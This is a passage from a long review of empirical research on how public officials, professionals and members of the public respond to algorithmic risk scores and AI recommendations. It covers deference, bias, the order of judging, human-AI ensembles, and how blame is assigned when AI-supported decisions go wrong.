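Polish counsellors nearly always accepted the software's result, but child welfare teams in Douglas County, Colorado, mostly worked as they would have without the score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed word-for-word transcripts of 41 meetings at which teams discussed 207 reports of suspected maltreatment. The county chose at random which teams would see the score, which ran from 1 to 20 and predicted the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years.

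The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. Teams paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they said the tool relied too heavily on old records and particular risk factors, or had no information about the family's current situation. They did not object to such tools in principle.

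An override rate would make little sense here, because the score did not recommend anything. Even a child with the highest score had only a 35% chance of removal, so about two in three such children would stay at home. A team that decided not to investigate one of them may well have been right.

The recordings began soon after the county introduced the tool, so they may not show what staff do once they are used to it. Transcripts also capture only the reasons people state, and a high score could make a team more suspicious without anyone mentioning it. But the larger randomised trial of the tool also found unexpectedly modest effects on decisions, which makes a strong hidden influence less likely.

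These teams kept their decision authority. The county's problem, unlike the Polish ministry's, is justifying paying for a tool that rarely affects what staff do.

### What supervisors can see

Staff also think about who might blame them. Albright (2023) studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. According to *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026), the study found that judges who followed an algorithm's recommendation were less exposed to blame if a released defendant committed another crime. A judge might therefore study a case carefully, doubt the recommendation and follow it anyway. The record would look the same as if the judge had trusted the algorithm completely.

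Arni and Körtner's experiment in the Swiss canton of Fribourg covered 3,183 jobseekers and 86 caseworkers between October 2013 and February 2014. An algorithm predicted how long each jobseeker would be unemployed, and caseworkers saw the prediction for a randomly chosen half of them. The canton wanted caseworkers to give early help to people at risk of long unemployment. Instead, they gave more attention to people with short predicted spells. They were more likely to schedule a second meeting with these jobseekers within a month, and these jobseekers left unemployment sooner.

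According to the researchers, the prediction removed an excuse. A supervisor who sees only a long spell of unemployment can't easily tell whether the caseworker did too little or the case was difficult. But if the jobseeker was predicted to find work quickly, a long spell makes the caseworker look bad, so caseworkers put extra effort into easy cases to avoid this.

Fear of blame fits some of the evidence well. The effect was largest when the caseworker also expected a short spell. In cases without a prediction, caseworkers did not work harder for people they considered easy to place, so a general preference for easy cases cannot explain the change. But the researchers inferred this fear from a formal model and did not observe supervisors blaming anyone.

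The Fribourg caseworkers made every decision themselves and received no recommendations. The prediction still led them to shift effort away from the people it was meant to help, because it changed what they might be held accountable for.

### Work outside the record

In some agencies, staff spend much of their time keeping a tool working. For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) spent eight months at a child welfare agency in the American Midwest that served about 900 families. They attended 55 meetings and interviewed 20 people. The agency used four algorithms every day, for purposes such as planning care for traumatised children, judging whether a foster placement would last and assessing the risk of sex trafficking. As a state contractor, it had to use the tools the state required, so its managers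 could not simply drop one that worked badly.

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, based on two years of fieldwork, describes what happened when tools worked badly. Caseworkers had to collect and enter information about families, then do "repair work" to restore the procedures and decisions that the tools had disrupted, without extra time or resources. The study concludes that the tools led to inconsistent and unreliable decisions. It also describes a simple tool, built around an understanding of trauma, that led to better outcomes for families. To get those results, the agency had to invest heavily in the conditions for using it properly.

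*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research which found that some child welfare workers changed the data they entered into a tool to avoid results they thought were wrong. As with the Polish questionnaire, a supervisor who counted overrides would take these cases as agreement with the tool. The workaround may protect a particular family, but it also corrupts the data people later use to judge or retrain the tool.

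Caseworkers at the Midwestern agency also had limited power over which services a family got. After they completed their assessments and made recommendations to a court, the parents' lawyers, the district attorney's office and a judge negotiated the services. In their 2022 analysis of the agency's case notes, Saxena and colleagues question the common belief that child welfare workers hold the most power in these cases. A caseworker there could be required to use a tool and fix the problems it caused without making the final decision.

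Other judgements go unrecorded even without an algorithm. In *Detective Work and Invisible Assessments*, Volckmar-Eeg and Andresen (2025) observed caseworkers at Nav, Norway's main welfare agency, as they assessed what services people needed. The caseworkers looked for clues in several sources and made many small judgements about what each clue meant. They often did not write down the reasoning that guided the search, so the file contained a conclusion without most of the steps behind it.

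The Norwegian study is about ordinary casework, not an AI tool, but it matters for any plan to let software prepare a case. The software would take over the search, including judgements that nobody had thought to list as decisions. Training an AI system on past files would not teach it those judgements.

Moon and colleagues tested a language model on written records of this kind. A large Canadian child welfare agency worried that it stayed involved with some families for too long, and wanted to know whether software could track their progress. Each family's service plan listed activities, such as learning to control anger. The researchers used Llama 3.1, a small model that can run on an agency's own computers, to judge whether each case note showed progress on a planned activity. One researcher also read all 6,031 notes from 100 closed cases and consulted two agency colleagues about unclear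 ones.

Agreement between the model and the researcher, measured with Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.604 for cases that lasted up to 145 days, 0.402 for those that lasted 233 to 387 days, and 0.470 for the longest. The model's results were therefore least reliable for long cases, which the agency most wanted to understand. The model tended to identify progress that the researcher did not.

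Llama 3.1 is far weaker than current models, which would probably come closer to the researcher's reading. Some of the difficulty would remain, because the plans in long cases often became outdated. For example, a plan might call for a parent and child to communicate better, and a court might then put the parent under house arrest, preventing visits. Notes about the arrest would not count as progress on the plan, but a caseworker would see that the family needed a new one. A better model could probably recognise this too if the agency asked the right question and the caseworker had recorded the relevant facts. The test used closed cases, so it does not show whether caseworkers would notice or correct the model's mistakes.

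### Where practice matches the interviews

Many of the frontline staff interviewed in other studies said they treated a tool as a second opinion, and the Colorado transcripts support this. The teams discounted scores for reasons that interviewees also gave, especially that software lacks context. The Midwestern fieldwork also confirms that frontline staff can bear the burden of correcting a tool's mistakes.

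Interviews and records both suggest that staff depart from a system more freely under some working arrangements than others. This may explain why Polish counsellors changed only one profile in 170, which seems to contradict staff's insistence that they make the decision. The counsellors worked under conditions much like those that frustrated caseworkers in Sweden.

The interviews and actual practice differ most clearly on whether human judgement corrects the system's errors. Interviewees often described it as a safeguard, and in Allegheny it was one when scores were wrong. In Sweden, however, departing from the system's recommendation made matters worse on average. Caseworkers would have had trouble learning this from their own experience, because they may find out that a jobseeker found work, but not whether the same person would have found it sooner under the decision they rejected.

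Systems also met managers' expectations unevenly. The Polish ministry wanted more standardised decisions. AlgorithmWatch reports that the computer's output was in effect the final decision in many places and one part of a wider assessment in others, and that staff sometimes adjusted decisions to meet claimants' expectations. People who gave the same answers could therefore be treated differently depending on where they lived, which was one of the problems the software was meant to solve.

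Interviews with managers and developers often left it unclear who answered for a system's design. In *Improvising Accountability*, Gagua (2025) spent a year and a half observing how people dealt with such a gap at a Dutch regulator that was developing AI to target its inspections. The regulator was expected to be transparent about these systems but lacked some of the formal structures for it, so staff improvised ways of accounting for their work. The preliminary findings suggest that staff may take on accountability even when no rule assigns it to them, although a business that wants to challenge an inspection would have no way of knowing whom to ask.

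## Experiments on people who receive AI recommendations

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Those advised by a discriminatory AI followed its advice as often as those advised by a fair one. The participants were not civil servants, but the researchers controlled who received which advice, so they could compare how similar people decide with different advice or with none. Office records rarely allow that comparison. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which announced the full report, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

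In the experiment described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), 528 members of the public played the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and, in a separate game, decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained AI models to predict these results. The fair AI used age, education, income and an interview score, and the discriminatory AI also used gender and nationality. In summer 2023, the professionals chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. Of these, 460 professionals decided without AI, 474 with the fair AI and 477 with the discriminatory one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

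The professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant about 55% of the time, only slightly more often than by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias.

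Even this weak influence changed who the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women over men. The fair AI removed that preference, and the discriminatory AI turned it into a preference for men. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. The professionals rejected a lot of advice, but they were no more likely to reject it when it came from the discriminatory AI.

The researchers had told the professionals that relying on the discriminatory AI might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how gender and nationality affected each grade. But the discriminatory models were more accurate, at about 91% compared with 85%, so rejecting their advice could cost money. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. An official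 who can see that a recommendation is discriminatory still needs a reason to reject it and an employer who will support that decision.

### An algorithm or a human expert

In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. In three Dutch experiments, participants played school board members who had to decide which of three new teachers would not have her contract renewed. They saw a short written evaluation of each teacher by a human resources officer, and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. Half read that an algorithm had produced the score, and the other half read that consultants had. Everyone read that the score was 95% accurate.

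The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide whether to trust the score or the evaluation. The table shows the share who followed the score by rejecting the lowest-scoring teacher.

| Participants | Date | Score from an algorithm | Score from human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
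| 1,345 civil servants | February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences among citizens were small enough to be due to chance, and civil servants followed the algorithm less often than they followed the human experts. So none of the experiments found that participants deferred more to machines than to people. But rejecting the score took little independence, since most participants sided with the human resources officer instead. An official who disagrees with a system without a colleague's written opinion to rely on is in a weaker position.

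Using citizens was somewhat realistic, because Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers. The civil servants came from ministries, municipalities, the police and other bodies, so most of them were probably as new to the task as the citizens.

### Advice that fits what people already believe

*Selective adherence* means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person it concerns. In their second and third experiments, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for it by giving the lowest-scoring teacher a common Moroccan surname in half of the cases. They analysed only participants of Dutch descent. Among citizens, 12.3% followed the low score when the teacher had a Moroccan surname, compared with 8.6% when she had a typical Dutch one.

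The evidence for this difference is fairly weak. The difference was statistically significant on a test that counts only differences in the predicted direction (p = 0.042), but not on the usual two-sided test (p = 0.083). Most of it also came from participants who thought the score was from human experts. The rates were 12.9% and 6.2% among these participants, and 11.6% and 10.6% among those who thought the score came from an algorithm. This contrast between the two groups could be due to chance, but the experiment gives little reason to think that algorithms make selective adherence worse.

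The civil servants showed the opposite pattern. They followed the low score against a teacher with a Moroccan surname in 5.0% of cases, compared with 8.3% for a Dutch surname. They answered weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials using a risk-scoring algorithm wrongly accused many families with dual nationality of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. Participants may also have wanted to appear unprejudiced, especially as the invitation came from a panel linked to the government. The result does not show that civil servants are generally less prone to selective adherence than citizens, or that any effect of the scandal lasted.

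The scandal probably also explains why civil servants distrusted the algorithm. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm's score and 8.8% followed the experts' score, a difference that could be due to chance.

Professional experience can have a similar effect to a stereotype. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) showed 124 Dutch police officers up to three scenarios: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system predicted the offenders' escape route and recommended one of two places to wait for them. Only some recommendations matched what officers had told the researchers they would expect, such as robbers leaving by the motorway. Half of the experimental conditions also included a short explanation.

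Officers rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. Trust averaged about 5.3 when the advice matched professional judgement. When the advice conflicted with it, trust averaged 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one. Matching had a statistically significant effect on trust, but explanations did not. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it.

Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust AI when it confirms what they already thought, but the averages suggest a milder effect, since even conflicting advice scored above the middle of the scale. Officers are not necessarily wrong to trust matching advice more. If they are usually right about escape routes, a system that agrees with them is more likely to be right too. The danger arises when the officers and the system share an error. For example, if both overestimate crime in one neighbourhood,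 each will appear to confirm the other.

The explanations were one sentence long and gave a general reason, for example that robbers often flee by motorway. An officer who already knew this learned little. The later paper *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer, 2025) argues that whether explanations lead to appropriate reliance depends on the person, the task and the organisation.

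### Shortlists that copy the AI's bias

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found a much stronger influence. They paid 528 people in the United States, recruited through a survey website, to shortlist candidates for jobs such as housekeeper and nurse practitioner. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five men. Two were white, and the other two were both Asian, both Black or both Hispanic. These four had similarly good résumés. The fifth man was clearly unqualified, so anyone who left him out had to choose a mostly white or mostly non-white shortlist.

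The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control how biased its recommendations were. The table shows their estimates for high-status jobs, based on 1,526 usable rounds across all jobs.

| What the AI recommended | Probability of a mostly white shortlist |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% |
| White and non-white candidates equally | 49% |
| White candidates about 74% of the time | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 90% |
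| White candidates about 26% of the time | 25% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% |

Participants copied the AI's bias almost exactly when it was moderate and resisted it only slightly when it was extreme. Even people who rated the AI's recommendations as poor were about 45% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when it recommended only non-white ones.

Some participants first took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations and is common in workplace bias training. They were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. None of the direct comparisons was statistically significant, so the result only weakly supports using such training as a safeguard.

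The four good candidates were about equally qualified, and participants had to leave one of them out. Following the AI was therefore a simple way to break the tie, and any single shortlist was easy to defend. The discrimination appeared only across many shortlists, so a person who handles a few cases would not see it. Public officials face similar ties when, for instance, they have fewer training places than suitable jobseekers.

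### Why the results differ

About one participant in ten followed the score in the Dutch school board experiments, while most American shortlists matched the AI's preference. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared an algorithm with a human adviser, which shows whether people treat machines differently, whereas Wilson and colleagues compared AI advice with no advice, which shows whether the advice has any influence. A human adviser with the same racial bias might have changed the American shortlists just as much. The Dutch comparison is more relevant to an office that replaces a human adviser with AI, and the American one to an office that gives AI advice to staff who previously decided alone.

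How easily people can see that the advice is wrong also matters. Dutch participants saw the score beside a written evaluation that contradicted it, whereas no single résumé in the American experiment contradicted the AI. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* quotes Wilson as saying that people accepted the AI's biases unless they were obvious. But visibility cannot explain everything, because the European professionals had been warned about the discriminatory AI and still followed its advice as often as the fair AI's. Knowing that advice is unfair does not make it less useful to someone whose pay depends on predicting performance.

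Low stakes may make people less careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed studies of AI advice, of which nine found automation bias and four did not. The four had all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Five of the nine had recruited online workers, who often try to finish as many tasks as possible, for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. This explanation fits the contrast between the American participants, who received a fixed fee, and the European professionals, whose choices affected their own pay and the applicants'. The Dutch citizens are an exception, because they also came from an online panel but mostly rejected the score.

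The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. The school board task required the same effort whichever teacher participants chose, whereas in many offices disagreeing with the system takes longer than agreeing.

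People also have their own beliefs about the system. Dutch participants read that the score was 95% accurate, yet about nine in ten did not follow it. They may not have believed the figure, or may have thought an evaluation by someone who knew the teacher was better evidence. In an American study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants who learned that a program was 68% accurate rarely changed their predictions about whether defendants would reoffend. An accuracy figure does not seem to determine how much people rely on a system, though they need one to judge when relying on it makes sense.

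### Judging before seeing the recommendation

An office can ask officials to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 people from Spain, most of them presumably without legal training. Participants read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. The AI's assessment matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group saw the AI's assessment first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The other group gave their own judgement first and then confirmed or changed the AI's assessment.

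When the AI was wrong, 66% of participants who judged before seeing its advice answered correctly, compared with 37% of those who saw the advice first. This advantage mostly disappeared once the group that judged first had also seen the advice. When participants confirmed or changed the AI's assessment, 43% of that group were correct, compared with 34% of the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

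Few people adopted the AI's wrong answer. Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were correct before seeing the advice and 32 were correct afterwards. Only 10 ended up agreeing with the AI, so the other 32 must have chosen "medium". The wrong advice mainly made people less sure. In a real office, that doubt could lead to a useful further check, or to a sanction if the rules treat medium risk as grounds for one.

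A second experiment used nine cases, three of them with wrong advice, and 260 Spanish speakers from several countries. Participants now rated guilt from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, those who judged before seeing the AI's assessment gave an average rating of 18, and those who saw it first gave 28. The advice therefore weakened the correct judgement, though both groups still leaned towards innocence on average.

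Seeing good advice early helped. In the first experiment, 63% of people who had seen the AI's correct assessments judged both of those cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who had not yet seen them. People who judge first may still benefit, because they see the advice before they settle the case.

Earlier studies found more benefit to the final decision when people made their own judgment before seeing the AI's. Agudo and colleagues report that in a study by Green and Chen, people who estimated a defendant's risk both before and after seeing an algorithm's assessment were the most accurate. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and replace it. Those who answered before seeing the AI's suggestion did better when it was wrong, although some still followed it.

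Even if judging first does not improve the result, it leaves useful evidence. An auditor could see what the official thought before seeing the AI's advice, how often the advice changed the decision and, where outcomes are known, whether the change helped. The auditor could learn none of this from an override rate. Judging first takes longer, however, because the official must examine every case before seeing the recommendation. An office that bought the AI to shorten that examination would lose much of the time saved, and officials in a hurry might enter a careless first answer because they expect to correct it later.

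### Combining separate judgements

A person and an AI can also judge the same case without seeing each other's answers, and a fixed rule then combines the two. Researchers call this a human-AI ensemble. Choudhary et al. (2023), in *Human-AI ensembles*, argue that it can help even when neither the person nor the AI is clearly more accurate, because they may make different mistakes.

Suppose both give numerical ratings that are right on average, with the same error variance σ². If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the average of the two ratings has an error variance of:

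σ²(1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging halves the variance when the errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), reduces it by a quarter at ρ = 0.5, and doesn't reduce it at ρ = 1. A model trained on officials' past decisions may repeat their mistakes, in which case combining its judgments with theirs would help much less than the accuracy of each suggests.

Averaging can also reduce bias if the biases differ. If managers rate minority candidates six points too low and an AI rates them two points too high, the average is two points too low. If both rate them too low, the average will be too low as well.

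Keppeler, Borchert and colleagues (2025), in *How ensembling AI and public managers improves decision-making*, compared public managers' and an AI's assessments of 695 real job candidates in public hiring and found that combining them may reduce ethnic bias. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating. In a separate experiment, 538 public managers gave equal weight to advice from AI and from people, which is consistent with the results from Dutch citizens.

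When Keppeler and colleagues reminded managers that discrimination in hiring is illegal, the managers may even have preferred the AI's advice. Dutch civil servants, by contrast, trusted an algorithm less after a discrimination scandal. Perhaps the legal reminder made managers think of human prejudice, while the scandal made civil servants think of biased software.

Combining separate judgements from a person and an AI in an ensemble guarantees that the person contributes something, but it takes away their final say. A manager whose rating counts for half cannot ensure that a candidate gets the job, and whoever sets the weights has authority over every case. For yes-or-no decisions, the office also needs a rule for disagreements. If a second official settles them, that official has the authority to decide and needs time to use it. An office that uses an ensemble should therefore not tell applicants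 that the AI only advised the manager.

### Restricting what the person can do

Some systems prevent a person from choosing options that the AI classifies as unsafe. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects people's sense of responsibility. They asked 274 online participants to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, six possible actions appeared on the screen, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. The AI left six, four, two or one of the actions available, depending on the group.

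Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash than the other groups, and felt that they had contributed less to it and had known less. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among participants with two, four or six actions. Only the single-action group made better decisions than the rest, so restricting the available actions improved safety only when it left participants no real choice.

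Participants offered only one action could still reject it, but across all groups, people rejected every option in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice because doing nothing would not have saved the drone. A caseworker who can refuse a recommendation but has no other way to help the client may face a similar choice.

In the last emergency, every action led to a crash by design. Participants answered the questions about responsibility right after it, and those with several options felt more responsible even though none of the options could have prevented the crash. People can therefore feel responsible because they had a choice, even if it gave them no power over the outcome. An employer could exploit this by offering officials choices that change nothing. Faas and colleagues warn designers against doing so and say that such choices should not satisfy legal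 requirements for human oversight.

### From a simulated task to a caseload

These experiments lasted minutes, whereas an official may use the same system for years. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think deference could grow as officials get used to reliable systems. Their reason is that researchers have mostly documented automation bias in fields such as aviation and healthcare, where people have long relied on automation. Experience might also teach officials where a system tends to fail, but only if they learn how their cases turned out. The European professionals complained that they lacked this feedback.

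The experiments also contained far more wrong or disputed advice than many offices would see. The AI was wrong in a third of Agudo and colleagues' cases, and the score and the written evaluation conflicted in every decision in the Dutch school board experiment. Someone who expects errors may read more carefully than an official whose system was right in the last 99 cases.

Participants had no supervisor to persuade, no daily target and no claimant who might appeal. Researchers gave them most of the relevant facts in a few lines, whereas much of a caseworker's skill is in finding facts and noticing what is missing. The advice was usually a score, a grade or a short recommendation. Current AI can write a detailed case summary, draft the decision and answer an official's objections, and any of these could make its advice more persuasive than the one-sentence explanations that police officers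 read.

Results from the laboratory and the field are hard to compare even when the task is similar. Agudo and colleagues modelled their experiments on RisCanvi, a Catalan system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials reportedly disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, but that figure covers all of its advice, right or wrong. In the first experiment, just 17% of participants accepted the AI's advice when it was wrong.

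An office could test how its staff respond to AI errors by giving them closed cases with some deliberately wrong recommendations. It could also withhold the AI's advice in a random share of current cases, much as Douglas County did with its risk score. Staff would then be working with their usual workload and supervisors, and the office could compare their decisions with and without the AI.

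## Whom the public blames when a supported decision goes wrong

Officials also have to consider what will happen to them if a decision turns out badly. Some research on AI in government predicts that officials will be blamed less if they followed the AI, because they can pass some of the blame on to the system. Another prediction is that they will be blamed more if they overrode it, because they must explain why they rejected advice that turned out to be right. Officials who believe both predictions have a reason to follow a recommendation they doubt, even if they are allowed to override it.

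The legal scholar Surden imagined a judge who releases a defendant despite a high risk score. The defendant commits another crime, and critics point to the score on file. "The safer route for the judge is to simply adopt the automated recommendation," Surden wrote. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy quote this passage in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024) and report experiments that presented a very similar case to the American public.

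### The judge and the drunk driver

Respondents read about a judge who had to decide whether to imprison a repeat drunk driver or grant probation. Each respondent read one of seven versions, chosen at random. In every version, the judge granted probation and the driver then caused another accident, which killed a pedestrian. In one version, the judge had no advice. In the other six, an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both recommended either probation or prison, so the judge either followed the advice or went against it. Respondents then rated from 1 to 10 how much blame each party deserved.

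A judge who agreed with the algorithm was predicted to get less blame than one who decided alone, and a judge who disagreed was predicted to get more. In two samples from 2021, with 2,765 respondents in all, judges got more blame in both cases than a judge who decided alone. The increase was about 9% of the whole scale (about 0.8 of a point) for agreeing and about 6% for disagreeing, and the difference between the two was not significant. An algorithm's advice had much the same effect as a probation officer's. Respondents did blame the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result.

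A third sample of 1,423 people, in March 2022, read only three versions, in which the judge received no advice, agreed with the algorithm or disagreed with it. This time, how much people blamed the judge did not differ significantly between versions. The safest reading of the three samples is therefore that the algorithm made little difference to that blame. People in the first two samples were also no less willing to vote for a judge who had used an algorithm.

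Respondents disagreed in ways the averages don't show. When the judge rejected the algorithm's advice, respondents who trusted experts most assigned about 33% more blame than those who trusted them least. Most respondents did not trust experts enough to blame the judge more for rejecting the advice than for deciding alone. Some thought that a judge who agreed with the algorithm had abdicated the duty to judge, and they blamed the judge more. Ozer and colleagues estimate that this view accounts for about two-thirds of the effect that agreeing had on blame, but that effect was not statistically significant in that sample, and they warn that the estimate is fragile.

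The scenario covers only mistakes in which the judge is too lenient. A judge who rejects the algorithm's advice and imprisons someone who would have done no harm also makes a mistake, but nobody can observe it. The experiments therefore cannot show how people would treat a judge who was harsher than the algorithm.

### Doctors who overrule the AI

Mock trials of doctors give the second prediction more support. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56% of jurors sided with the patient when no AI was involved. That share fell to 50% when an AI had also missed the bleeding and rose to nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

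The difference between the radiologist and the judge may lie in the kind of output the AI gave them. A scan either shows bleeding or does not, and the AI had found the bleeding. The sentencing algorithm had only recommended prison, and a judge could reject that advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, such as thinking prison too harsh. Public offices make both kinds of decision. A benefits official who overlooks undeclared income that software has found is in much the same position as the radiologist. A social worker who leaves a child at home despite a high risk score is more like the judge, but if the child is then harmed, people may see the score in hindsight as a discovery that the social worker ignored.

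Jurors were more lenient when they were told about the AI's mistakes. When the AI had also missed the bleeding, half of the participants sided with the patient, but only a third did so if they were told how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, said that people who know AI is imperfect also have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it. An agency that keeps accuracy figures from its staff, as the Swedish employment service did, may therefore deprive them of a defence.

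The order of work mattered too. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up from March 2026, in which 282 mock jurors considered the same missed bleed. The AI always flagged the scan as abnormal. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's finding already available, nearly 75% of jurors found a failure in the duty of care, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's finding. Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's advice may protect officials, even if it does little to improve their decisions. But the jurors may have given the radiologist credit just for looking twice.

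A third mock malpractice case separates the effect of following the AI's advice from the effect of following normal practice. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 2,808 people in the United States and Germany about a cancer patient whose chemotherapy had harmed her. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table groups their average ratings by the dose the patient received.

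| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | US public | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard | Unusual | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Unusual | Standard | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |

Ratings were higher when the AI had recommended the dose, whether the dose was standard or unusual. Among Americans, this difference was statistically significant for both doses. Among the German public it was significant only for the standard dose, and among German doctors only for the unusual one. All three groups judged a doctor most harshly for departing from both the AI's advice and normal practice. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, accepting and rejecting its advice seemed about equally reasonable.

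If the same holds in public offices, officials who reject an odd recommendation to follow their usual practice have some protection, but those who depart from both the AI and the usual practice have very little. That would worry a caseworker who wants to be lenient in an unusual case. However, the experiment had no version without AI, so it cannot show how much agreeing with the AI protects people and how much disagreeing harms them.

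### Blaming the office

People may react differently when they judge an organisation rather than one official. Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands about discrimination by public bodies. Respondents held the organisation no less responsible when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. They held it more responsible if it had developed the algorithm itself than if an outside developer had.

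This gives public bodies a bad incentive. An agency that buys its system may be unable to find out how it works, as American cities discovered when suppliers called such information proprietary. If the public also blames that agency less, the agency has less reason to insist on better terms. The pattern also appears outside AI. *A cross-cultural replication of “citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure”* extended earlier research to Hong Kong and South Korea in an experiment with 3,600 people. It found some support for the theory that politicians receive less blame for a service's failure when the service has been contracted out.

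Chinese respondents were more forgiving of AI than Dutch ones. Tao, Wan and Wen (2025), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims’ deservingness information*, asked 1,098 Chinese citizens about administrative errors. The respondents blamed government authorities less when AI had made the error or helped an official make it than when an official had made it without AI.

National experience may explain part of the difference. Dutch citizens had learned from the childcare benefits scandal that an algorithm can do serious harm and that a government can be forced to answer for it. Some Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to criticise the authorities in a survey, but that alone would not explain the result, because the reluctance should have applied to human errors too.

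The two studies also asked about different wrongs. People may see a machine's administrative error as an accident, whereas discrimination is a wrong in itself. But people do not always fully blame an organisation for discrimination either. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* reports eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring, in which people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less likely to hold the company responsible, because they saw less prejudice behind the algorithm's decisions. Perhaps the Dutch respondents cared less about motive because they expect a public body to treat everyone equally. Testing that would require asking people in both countries about the same case in a company and in a public body.

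Since Chinese respondents were also more lenient about AI-assisted errors, an agency might escape some blame even if an official made the final decision. *Balancing Automation and Discretion* (2026), a German study by Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues, compared reactions to different divisions of work between people and AI, though it measured perceived fairness and willingness to use the service rather than blame. Its 43 participants renewed an identity card and applied for social housing at a self-service kiosk, with researchers simulating the AI. The AI decided alone for some participants, decided under human supervision for others, and advised a human decision-maker for the rest.

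The ratings did not differ significantly between the three arrangements, but with about 14 people in each, only a very large difference would have been detectable. In the interviews, participants valued human involvement but wanted it to be meaningful rather than symbolic. They wanted to explain their circumstances before the decision and to talk to someone afterwards, which would make it easier to appeal. An official who only confirms the AI's decision would not give them either opportunity.

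### Sharing responsibility with a machine

In the judge experiments, people could blame the judge and the algorithm as much as they liked. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people instead had to divide responsibility between the two members of a pair that processed bank loans. The pair was either two people or a person and an AI system. Participants learned that the pair had made a mistake, but not which member had caused it, and then set the split on a slider from 0 to 100. In some versions they imagined being a member of the pair, and in others they judged an employee.

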